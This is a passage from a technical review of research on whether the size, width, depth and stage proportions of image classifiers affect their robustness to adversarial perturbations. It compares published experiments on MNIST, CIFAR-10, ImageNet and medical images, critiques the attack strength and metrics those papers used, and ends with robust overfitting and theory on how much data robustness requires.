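The CW result is weaker evidence for the other half of Sun and colleagues' conclusion, that width has no effect. They specify the Euclidean norm for CW but give no cap on the distance. Without a cap, CW should eventually succeed on almost any image, so its success rate could stay the same even if a wider network forced it to make larger changes. A fairer test would compare the distances that CW needs, or run PGD on the gap between scores at the same pixel limit.

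Sun and colleagues found one benefit of capacity that held under the CW attack. A convolutional network resisted every attack better than either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine. The linear models were also much less accurate on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and Sun and colleagues admit that this affects the comparison even when they score only correctly classified images.

### Replications with more networks and stronger attacks

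Borji (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*. An overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. Borji trained 26 small convolutional networks, five times each, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. The networks had roughly ten thousand to a million parameters. Performance under FGSM and 20-step PGD rose with the parameter count and then levelled off, although some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

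"Performance" here is the average of clean and robust accuracy, so higher clean accuracy raises it directly. Borji therefore also divided each network's results by its clean accuracy. The trend weakened but did not disappear, which suggests that clean accuracy explains part of the gain.

Masking could explain the rest, since Borji did not run CW or AutoAttack. His PGD attack was also weak for MNIST, because its 20 steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by at most 0.157 from its starting point, about half the usual limit of 0.3.

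The parameter count is a poor measure of capacity in this experiment. One MNIST network has 200 filters in each convolutional layer and about 1.65 million parameters, while another has only 50 filters per layer but about 1.46 million parameters. The second network has no pooling, so its fully connected layer receives 28,800 values, compared with 3,200 in the first, and contains almost all of the network's parameters. Borji takes his results as support for Bubeck and Sellke's theorem on overparameterisation, but the theorem concerns how many parameters a robust network needs, and a network can have that many without being robust.

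In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest that published results conflict because some attacks failed unnoticed. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths, from too small to fit the training data to heavily overparameterised.

They attacked these networks with PGD under several limits on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, up to 1.5 for the fully connected MNIST networks, 3.0 for the convolutional MNIST networks and 0.3 for the CIFAR-10 networks. They then repeated the test with AutoAttack and used a tool by Pintor and colleagues to check for six known signs of a failed attack, such as uninformative gradients.

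None of the six indicators was triggered. For all three designs, the widest networks had clearly lower error rates than the narrowest under both PGD and AutoAttack. Gupta and colleagues plot these rates but don't tabulate robust accuracies. Clean accuracy also improved with width, but robustness kept improving with extra parameters after clean accuracy had stopped, so clean accuracy alone can't explain the gain in robustness.

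This is the best evidence that size alone gives some robustness, and the AutoAttack results are the stronger part of it. The PGD attack took 100 steps of 0.001. If each step changes every pixel by 0.001, as in the algorithm Gupta and colleagues give, the attack can move an MNIST image by at most 2.8 in Euclidean distance, which is less than the largest limit they tested. AutoAttack, which sets its step sizes automatically, showed the same trend. The CIFAR-10 result covers only small perturbations, since its largest limit, 0.3, is below the usual 0.5.

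Gupta and colleagues attribute the contradictions to failed attacks, but this explanation is less convincing than their measurements. A failed attack can only make a network look more robust than it is. Failed attacks could make large networks falsely appear more robust than small ones, but Gupta and colleagues found that large networks are still more robust under reliable attacks. To explain why others found small networks more robust, the attacks would have to fail on the small networks, and Gupta and colleagues did not rerun those experiments. Some of the opposing work they cite didn't use adversarial attacks. Fu and Chen analysed sensitivity to input changes in 1993, and Sagawa and colleagues studied networks that rely on misleading cues such as the background of a photograph.

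Recent studies of architecture have mostly used adversarially trained networks. *NERO-Net* (2026), a paper on automated network design, calls this a flaw because it makes the architecture's contribution hard to isolate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares image classifiers with different architectures and training methods, using both FGSM and PGD and the AutoAttack evaluation. Nearly all the conclusions were the same under AutoAttack as under FGSM and PGD. In two settings, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. These results make it less likely that weak attacks have badly distorted comparisons between architectures, but the experiment did not vary size on its own.

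### Medical images

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and found that architecture affected robustness more than size did, although extra depth within one type of network helped slightly. They also found that more accurate models tended to be less robust, with the perturbation needed to fool a model varying in proportion to the logarithm of its clean error. Higher clean accuracy in larger models would therefore hide a robustness benefit of size rather than create one.

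Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) reported in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* that smaller networks are more robust on medical images. They compared four ResNets of 8 to 50 layers with CBR-LargeT, a plain network with five convolutional layers. The tasks were to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, melanoma in photographs of skin, and several eye diseases in retinal scans. They trained each network ten times on different splits of the data. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, in per cent.

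| Network | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 96.4 / 88.4 | 96.4 / 92.6 | 96.3 / 78.4 |
| ResNet-8 | 97.4 / 15.1 | 95.5 / 53.3 | 95.5 / 55.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 97.5 / 7.1 | 95.0 / 38.2 | 95.0 / 35.2 |
| ResNet-32 | 97.4 / 0.4 | 95.1 / 41.8 | 95.1 / 38.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.9 / 0.8 | 95.2 / 43.6 | 95.2 / 36.1 |

The clean accuracies are too similar to explain gaps this large, if they are correct. They may not be, because the four ResNets have identical clean accuracies on the skin photographs and the retinal scans, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The table also exaggerates the typical gap, because Rodriguez and colleagues chose the perturbation limit for each dataset that most separated the best and worst networks.

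The attack was strong enough to show that the ResNets are fragile, because a better attack could only lower their scores. CBR-LargeT's robustness is less certain. On the chest X-rays, 20 steps of PGD lowered its accuracy to 88.4%, barely below the 88.8% under FGSM. Its loss may be nearly linear, in which case extra steps add little, or PGD may have been failing. Rodriguez and colleagues did not run CW, AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

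It is also doubtful that CBR-LargeT is the smallest network. Rodriguez and colleagues call it the least complex but don't give parameter counts. Its convolutional layers alone have about 8.5 million weights, because the filters are 7 by 7 pixels and their number doubles at each layer, from 32 to 512. A standard ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, but ResNets with 8 to 32 layers can have well under a million. CBR-LargeT is the shallowest network, but it also differs from the others in its filter size and lack of skip connections. Any of these three differences could explain its robustness.

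The four ResNets allow a cleaner comparison. ResNet-8 was the most robust of them under PGD on all three datasets. Depth made no consistent difference from 20 layers upwards on the skin photographs or the retinal scans, where standard deviations across the ten runs were about 8 to 16 points. The two deepest ResNets did slightly better than the two shallowest under FGSM on the retinal scans.

### The complexity of the boundary in two dimensions

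Rodriguez and colleagues blame the fragility of the larger networks on a more complex decision boundary that passes closer to the images. They support this with pictures, which they made in three steps:

1. They took the output of the network's last fully connected layer for every image, including the adversarial samples.
2. They reduced these outputs to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together but doesn't preserve distances in general.
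3. They fitted a nearest-neighbour classifier to the resulting points and coloured the plane by its predictions.

In these pictures, the points for ResNet-50 crowd along a winding boundary, while those for CBR-LargeT are mostly far from it.

The winding in the pictures must come from t-SNE and the nearest-neighbour classifier, not from the network's own boundary. In the space of the last layer's outputs, the points where two classes have equal scores form a flat surface for networks of any size. The earlier layers have already straightened out any complexity the boundary has in the space of images.

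Distances in the t-SNE plots are just as hard to interpret. The perturbation limit applies to the input images. Two images that differ by a tiny perturbation can have very different last-layer outputs, and t-SNE distorts the distances between those outputs, so a point close to the drawn boundary may belong to an image that is hard to attack.

The complexity that is supposed to explain the adversarial samples may even come from the samples themselves. A successful attack moves an image's last-layer output into the region of the wrong class. If the nearest-neighbour classifier received the true labels of these samples, it would draw small islands of the true class around them, so a network that the attack fooled more often would get a more complicated picture. Rodriguez and colleagues don't specify which labels they used.

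Their results after adversarial training also count against the explanation. The pictures became more complicated for all three datasets, but the networks became much more robust. If a complicated picture indicated fragility, the networks should have become less robust. Among these adversarially trained networks, ResNet-8 was the most robust on the X-rays and skin photographs, and ResNet-50 was the most robust on the retinal scans, where it also had by far the highest accuracy on clean images. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the dimensions loses information and that the pictures can't fully represent the boundary.

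They offer saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, as further evidence. For CBR-LargeT the marked pixels were concentrated in the medically relevant part of the image, while for ResNet-50 they were scattered. This fits a different explanation, in which the larger network relies on weak patterns that a small perturbation can change. That explanation doesn't require the decision boundary to have an unusual shape.

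Other researchers have inferred complex boundaries from attack results alone. Sun and colleagues found that networks became easier to attack when they had to distinguish more classes, and attributed this to more complicated boundaries without measuring them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) tested network intrusion classifiers of five depths and found that deeper ones were more vulnerable on average to FGSM and two iterative attacks. It suggests "convoluted decision boundaries" as the reason, but this is a conjecture, and the data are not images. Where researchers have directly measured the regions around images, architecture has made little difference. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds that a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, both with standard training, differ far less from each other than standard networks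 differ from adversarially trained ones.

### A parameter fit across 36 vision models

The widest range of sizes is in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), who tested 36 vision models with about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. For a model with $N$ parameters, they fitted the attack success rate, in per cent, as

$$\text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} N.$$

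A tenfold increase in parameters therefore goes with a fall of about 13 points, and a doubling with a fall of about 4. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

These attacks are very different from PGD. The success rate is an average over six categories of altered images:

- random changes in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two types of geometric pattern laid over the image
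- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image dataset
- ImageNet-C, which contains corruptions such as noise and blur
- ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes

The alterations have no fixed perturbation limit, and many are easy to see. More importantly, nobody searched for the change that would most harm a particular model's performance. A model could classify all of these images well and still misclassify every image under PGD. The fit therefore describes average performance on altered images and does not show whether larger models resist a worst-case attack.

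The success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before they were altered, so clean accuracy doesn't directly produce the trend. For some datasets the unaltered originals don't exist, so Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the success rate as $1-R$, using clean accuracy from a similar dataset. They checked this estimate on 684 combinations of model and attack for which they had both original and altered images. The estimate was 3.09 points too low on average, because some alterations corrected answers that had been wrong. The same bias could affect Kurakin and colleagues' ratio, though probably less, since their attacks try to cause errors.

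Larger models also tend to have more training data. The correlation between the two in this sample was 0.59, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 12.53\,\log_{10} N - 0.46\,\log_{10} D,$$

where $D$ is the number of training images. The effect of model size hardly changed, while the effect of a tenfold increase in data fell from 3.16 points in a separate fit to 0.46.

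This adjustment does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. SwinV2-L, with 198 million parameters, had a success rate of 16.8%, although the first formula predicts about 30%. This 13-point difference is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. The DINOv2 family gives a better comparison, since its four models, from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters, all used the same 142 million training images. Their success rates fell as size increased, to 10.3% for the largest.

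Most of the 36 models, including the DINOv2 family, are vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of through stacked convolutions. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so it is unknown whether the same models would show any trend with size under PGD or AutoAttack.

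## Changing width and depth in adversarially trained networks

Madry et al. widened all three main stages of their CIFAR-10 network by the same factor, so their experiment doesn't show which of the extra filters helped. Later researchers varied width and depth separately, and then stage by stage. Most of them used WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters. In the name WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the widening factor, which multiplies the number of filters in every stage.

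### Accuracy and stability as separate terms

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, asked whether width helps a network to give the right answer or to keep the same answer under attack. They mainly used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has a separate term for each:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

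Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ, and is zero when they are identical. The clean term $L$ rewards correct answers on unperturbed images, while the stability term penalises changes in the probabilities under attack. The stability term doesn't contain the correct class $y$, so a network that gives every image the same probabilities makes it zero.

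The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the clean term and the stability term. Suppose there are two classes and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.9 to 0.6. The clean term is 0.11 and the stability term is 0.23 before weighting. If the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6 instead, the terms are 0.36 and 0.02. At $\lambda=6$, the usual setting, the less confident network has a much lower loss (0.49 compared with 1.46).

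Wu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10 (roughly 0.5, 12 and 46 million parameters). In the table, an image is stable if the attack doesn't change its predicted class, right or wrong, and robust if it is also correctly classified. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last three rows use the $\lambda$ that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

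| Widening factor | $\lambda$ | Clean | Robust | Stable | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 47.8% | 69.3% | 0.627 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 54.5% | 68.3% | 0.645 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 54.2% | 67.3% | 0.638 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 48.0% | 71.9% | 0.651 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 55.6% | 72.0% | 0.682 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 56.4% | 72.0% | 0.686 |

At $\lambda=6$, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but fewer stable images. Wu and colleagues concluded that width makes networks more vulnerable to perturbations and that robust accuracy rises only when the gain in clean accuracy exceeds the loss of stability.

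The last column suggests a less worrying explanation for the TRADES results. The narrowest network kept 63% of its correct answers under attack and the widest kept 64%, so correct answers were not easier to overturn in the widest network. The narrowest network had more stable images only because it made more mistakes, and about 90% of those mistakes were stable. PGD lowers the probability of the correct class, which rarely changes an answer that is already wrong.

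With ordinary adversarial training, however, increasing width made correct predictions less robust. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy fell from 0.62 at widening factor 1 to 0.59 at factor 10, much as it had in Madry et al.'s experiment.

The small drop in robust accuracy between factors 5 and 10 is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues tested their $\lambda=6$ networks with several attacks, and the wider network was slightly less robust only under PGD. It was more robust under CW (54.0% against 53.1%), FAB (52.7% against 52.1%) and Square Attack (57.6% against 56.8%).

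### The Lipschitz explanation

Wu and colleagues attributed the drop in stability to the local Lipschitz constant, $K$, the largest ratio of change in the loss to change in the image within the perturbation limit. An attacker can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon K$. For a fully connected network with $H$ layers of $m$ units, they proved that $K$ is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$, so the bound doubles when the width quadruples. They also estimated $K$ during TRADES training from the largest gradient in ten attack steps, and found higher values in wider networks.

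The measurement is better evidence than the theorem, because an upper bound that grows with width doesn't show that $K$ itself grows, and the proof assumes a very wide network whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Even if $K$ does grow, the decision boundary doesn't necessarily get closer. For a linear classifier, doubling both the score gap and the gradient leaves every adversarial sample where it was. Width reduces stability this way only if the gradient grows faster than the score gap.

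### Raising the weight with width

The remedy is to give the stability term more weight in wider networks. The best $\lambda$ in the experiment was 9 at widening factor 1, 12 at factor 5 and 18 at factor 10. At factor 10, increasing $\lambda$ from 6 to 18 raised robust accuracy by 2.25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

Trying six values of $\lambda$ on the widest network took 192 GPU hours, so Wu and colleagues developed a cheaper method, width-adjusted regularisation. They first tuned $\lambda$ on a very thin network and recorded the ratio $\zeta$ of the clean term to the stability term at the end of training, which was 30. While training a wide network, they then updated the weight at each step:

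$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(\lambda+0.1\Big(\zeta-\frac{\text{clean term}}{\text{stability term}}\Big),\,0\Big).$$

If the stability term grows too large relative to the clean term, the ratio drops below $\zeta$ and $\lambda$ rises. At widening factor 10, the method produced $\lambda=16.4$ and reached 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 GPU hours, about the same accuracy as manual tuning.

A larger weight $\lambda$ helps less under some other attacks than under PGD. In a separate evaluation of the widest network, raising $\lambda$ from 6 to 18 added 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB, 0.6 under CW and 0.4 under Square Attack. Under AutoAttack, Wu and colleagues report 54.73% for their method and 53.08% for the published TRADES model of the same size, but their method also includes a change to the learning-rate schedule to reduce overfitting. Most of the gain from width came from the first increase.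 With the best $\lambda$ for each network, going from factor 1 to 5 added 7.6 points under PGD, and going from 5 to 10 added 0.8.

### Setting each stage separately

A WideResNet-34-10 has three stages, each with five residual blocks of two convolutional layers. The stages have 160, 320 and 640 filters per layer and process the image at resolutions of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. The last stage is the widest, so it contains about 35 million of the network's 46 million parameters.

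Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, gave each of a network's three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among the networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 percentage points. The standard design, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its first, second and third stages.

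Changing one stage at a time gave the same pattern. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the stages had a similar effect. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 (standard) | 10, 10, 10 | 46M | about 52% |
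| 9, 7, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 22.2M | about 54% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 4 | 17.1M | 55.0% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 4.3M | 54.1% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1M | 50.9% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 8 | 68.1M | 55.4% |

A network with 4.3 million parameters was therefore about 2 points more robust than the standard one with 46 million. With the proportions fixed, adding parameters still improved robustness, but by much less as the networks grew. Quadrupling the parameters from 1.1 to 4.3 million added 3.2 points, while going from 17.1 to 68.1 million added less than half a point.

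The last stage can also be too small. Removing it left the network about 2 points less robust than the standard design. Cutting it to one block with a widening factor of 2 brought robust accuracy back down to about 52%, which still matched the standard network while using about 70% fewer parameters.

These rankings depend on PGD, so Huang, Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare the largest design, WRN-34-R, with WideResNet-34-12, which has a similar number of parameters (66.5 million) but is widened uniformly. With ordinary adversarial training, WRN-34-R was 2.3 points ahead under PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack (50.0% against 49.2%). Its lead under AutoAttack was 1.6 points with TRADES and 0.6 with a method that uses 500,000 extra images. WRN-34-R stayed ahead under the stronger attack, but the PGD figures probably exaggerate its lead.

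### Why a smaller last stage might help

Huang, Wang and colleagues also turn to the Lipschitz constant, this time of the whole network. For a fully connected network with layer widths $h_j$ and independent Gaussian weights of standard deviation $\sigma_j$, they bound its expected value by

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

and they prove a similar bound for convolutional layers. If the $\sigma_j$ stay fixed, doubling every width multiplies each factor by $\sqrt2$, and adding layers makes the product grow exponentially. They see a trade-off in which adversarial training needs capacity, but capacity makes the output more sensitive to the input.

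However, the $\sigma_j$ usually shrink as layers widen, because common initialisation methods set them in proportion to $1/\sqrt{h}$. With $\sigma=\sqrt{2/h}$ and equal widths, each factor is $2\sqrt2$ regardless of width. The bound then grows with width only if training enlarges the weights of wide networks more than those of narrow ones.

The theorem also does not explain why the last stage is special. The three stages have the same number of convolutional layers, so narrowing any one of them by the same proportion lowers the bound by about the same factor. In the trained networks, narrowing the first stage reduced the Lipschitz constant of its own blocks but not of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage did reduce the constant of the whole network, but robust accuracy did not improve, so a lower Lipschitz constant is not enough to improve it. Huang, Wang and colleagues conjecture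 that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output, while the early stages need their capacity to fit the perturbed images.

### Very deep networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, also studied how networks fit perturbed images, training ResNets of 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and the attacker had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so the robust accuracies are not comparable with those above.

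Robust accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD rose with every increase in depth, from 42.2% with 152 layers to 43.8% with 200, 44.6% with 338, 46.2% with 518 and 46.7% with 638. The total gain was 4.8 points under 10 steps and 4.5 under 2,000, so it persisted under the longer attack. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy with standard training. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks deep enough for ordinary images still underfit perturbed ones.

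Clean accuracy also rose, from 62.1% to 67.2%, so extra depth helped the adversarially trained networks in general. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy increased only from 0.68 to 0.69.

This steady benefit from depth may be consistent with the CIFAR-10 results. A standard ResNet-152 has four stages with 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks, so most of its depth is in the third stage and little is in the last. If the deeper versions keep that pattern, their extra blocks are in the earlier stages, where depth also helped in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

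Xie and Yuille gained far more from changing the training method. Their ResNet-152 reached 20.9% robust accuracy when each batch mixed perturbed and unperturbed images, and 39.2% when they removed the unperturbed ones. They attribute the gap to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance across a batch. These statistics differ between the two kinds of image, and keeping separate statistics for each restored nearly all the lost robustness. Kurakin and colleagues had also mixed the two kinds of image on ImageNet, which may partly explain the poor results that led them to suspect that much larger networks were needed.

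### The effect of initialisation

Theoretical work disagrees about whether width and depth help at all. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, traced part of the disagreement to the random weights with which training starts. They measured how much a small random perturbation changes a network's output on average, to first order. For a fully connected ReLU network with $L$ layers of $m$ units, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs, they proved that this sensitivity, divided by the size of the perturbation, is at most of order

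$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{L^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\tfrac{o}{d}}\Big)\,\gamma^{L-2}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ depends on the initialisation. The proof covers lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

As width increases, the bound first grows because of the square root, then falls towards a constant as the exponential dominates. The turning point is a width of order $L^3$, so deeper networks need far more width before widening them further lowers the bound. Wu and colleagues' bound, in contrast, keeps growing as $\sqrt m$. The two results are compatible because both are upper limits, and the lower one is more informative. It implies that very wide networks need not become more sensitive on average.

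The effect of depth depends on $\gamma$. With He initialisation, which is common for ReLU networks, $\gamma=1$ and the bound grows with depth. With LeCun initialisation, whose weights have half the variance, $\gamma=\sqrt2/2$ and the bound shrinks exponentially. This is less of an advantage than it seems, because a ReLU discards about half of the signal's energy at each layer and LeCun initialisation doesn't compensate, so the scores of an untrained network shrink along with its sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such deep networks are difficult to train.

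Their MNIST experiments, on networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer, showed both patterns. When the initialisation was much smaller, which lets the weights move further, increasing the width reduced the sensitivity of two-layer networks throughout.

These results concern random perturbations and standard training, so they can't settle what happens in an adversarially trained ResNet. ResNets also have skip connections and usually batch normalisation, which affect how signals grow from layer to layer but aren't covered by the theorem. The results do show that a claim such as "depth hurts robustness" is incomplete unless the initialisation is stated.

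### Newer architectures and training recipes

Later work also supports a smaller last stage. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths on CIFAR-10, mainly with TRADES. They found no substantial correlation between total depth or width and robust accuracy. The best networks again had fewer blocks and lower widening factors in the last stage, with depths in a ratio of about 2:2:1 and widening factors of about 2:2.5:1. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, but narrowing them too far quickly made them worse.

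Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet. For every stage except the last, they divided the number of filters by the number of blocks, then averaged these ratios. The most robust networks had an average between 7.5 and 13.5, while a standard ResNet-50 has 32. When they changed ResNet-50's blocks per stage from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1, and narrowed the stages to bring the average down to 9, accuracy under PGD at 4/255 rose from 30.6% to 33.9%, with the parameter count almost unchanged at about 26 million. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier paper from largely the same group, had already arrived at these four depths, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

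Peng and colleagues also changed the first layers, the residual blocks and the activation function. They tested the full redesign on CIFAR-10 with a newer training method that adds images from a diffusion model to the data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Standard design | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37M | 1 million | 61.7% | 65.1% |
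| WideResNet-34-12 | 67M | 1 million | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 1 million | 65.0% | 66.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 50 million | 70.7% | 71.1% |

With a million generated images, the redesigned 37-million-parameter network matched the standard one with 267 million. But the benefit of the redesign fell from 3.5 points in the smallest network to 1.3 in the largest, and to 0.4 with 50 million generated images. Good proportions seem to matter most when parameters and data are limited. The extra data also increased the benefit of size. Going from 37 to 267 million parameters improved the standard design by 3.4 points with generated images and by 1.7 without them.

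Research from 2026 mostly agrees with these earlier findings. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares a ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-28-10 under TRADES and finds the wider network only slightly more robust. In both networks, robustness was highest when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. *NERO-Net* still cites the smaller last stage as potentially useful.

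*Concave Certificates* (2026) addresses the concern that larger networks generalise worse under adversarial training. In ten runs per setting on 1,000 MNIST images, the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as width or depth increased. However, a network can have a small gap and still have low accuracy on both sets, and MNIST is an easy dataset.

### Parameter count and computation

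Comparing networks with equal parameter counts does not control for computation. A filter weight in the first stage of a WideResNet acts at 1,024 positions in the image, while one in the last stage acts at only 64. As a result, the last stage of WideResNet-34-10 performs only about a third of the computation, despite having about three-quarters of the parameters. Moving parameters from the last stage to the earlier ones keeps the total the same but greatly increases the computation per image.

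This happened with WRN-34-R. Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained it with TRADES alongside standard WideResNets and their own RobustResNets, which have new proportions and a different residual block. Computation is measured in billions of operations per image, and each accuracy is the average of three runs under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Computation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
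| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.2 | 51.7% |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.6 | 52.0% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 19.1 | 53.2% |
| WideResNet-46-14 | 128M | 18.6 | 52.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 38.8 | 52.8% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.1 | 54.4% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4 | 56.3% |

WRN-34-R beat WideResNet-34-12 by 1.3 points with almost the same number of parameters, but it used twice as much computation. It beat WideResNet-46-14, which used about as much computation as WRN-34-R, by only 0.6 points. Roughly half of the apparent benefit of moving parameters forward may therefore come from the extra computation. The 0.6-point lead is still notable because WRN-34-R had only about half as many parameters as WideResNet-46-14.

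Parameter count is a reasonable guide to capacity within one family of networks. Robust accuracy rose with size among both the uniformly widened WideResNets and the RobustResNets, though a sevenfold increase added only 1 or 2 points. Parameter count can misrank networks from different families, as when RobustResNet-A1 beat a WideResNet with 14 times as many parameters. The new residual block explains only part of that result. When Huang, Lu and colleagues kept the ordinary block and changed only the depths and widths, a network of about 19 million parameters was still more robust than the 267-million-parameter WideResNet.

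## Scaling laws for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Once a network fits its perturbed training images, as Madry et al.'s wide network did, it can improve only by generalising better, which depends on the training data as well as the network. An experiment that enlarges the network but keeps the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images may therefore understate the benefit of size.

### Robust overfitting

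Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured robust test accuracy throughout adversarial training. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% even though the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In standard training, by contrast, networks can usually fit their training images completely without losing test accuracy.

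The same thing happened on all four datasets they tried. The table gives accuracy on test images under PGD.

| Dataset | Pixel limit | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The loss of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 is about four times what Madry et al. gained by widening their network. Choosing when to stop training can therefore matter more than a large difference in network size.

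The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that was most robust on them. For a ResNet-18, this version had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% reached by the best version during training. When stopped at its best point, ordinary adversarial training slightly outperformed the published TRADES result (57.7% against 56.6%), so part of the apparent progress in training methods came from stopping at the right time.

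Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found robust overfitting in all of them, with final robust accuracy well below the best reached during training. But the best robust accuracy kept rising with width.

Extra data helped much more than the usual remedies for overfitting. Penalising large weights, masking patches of the images and blending pairs of images did not improve much on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier raised the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

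### Why robustness can require more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust generalisation can need far more data than ordinary generalisation. In their Gaussian example, each input has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ of $1$ or $-1$:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z.$$

The vector $\theta$ is the centre of one class, $-\theta$ is the centre of the other, and $z$ is random noise. Suppose every coordinate of $\theta$ is $1$ or $-1$. A simple learning method multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get weights $w$, and predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. With $n$ examples, each weight is the correct value plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

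On a clean input, the noise in different weights mostly cancels out, and the correct class leads by about $d$. As with any linear classifier, an attacker can reduce this lead by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The noise no longer cancels, because the absolute values of the weights add up. When the noise is large, $\|w\|_1$ is about $d\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, so the lead survives only if

$$n > \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

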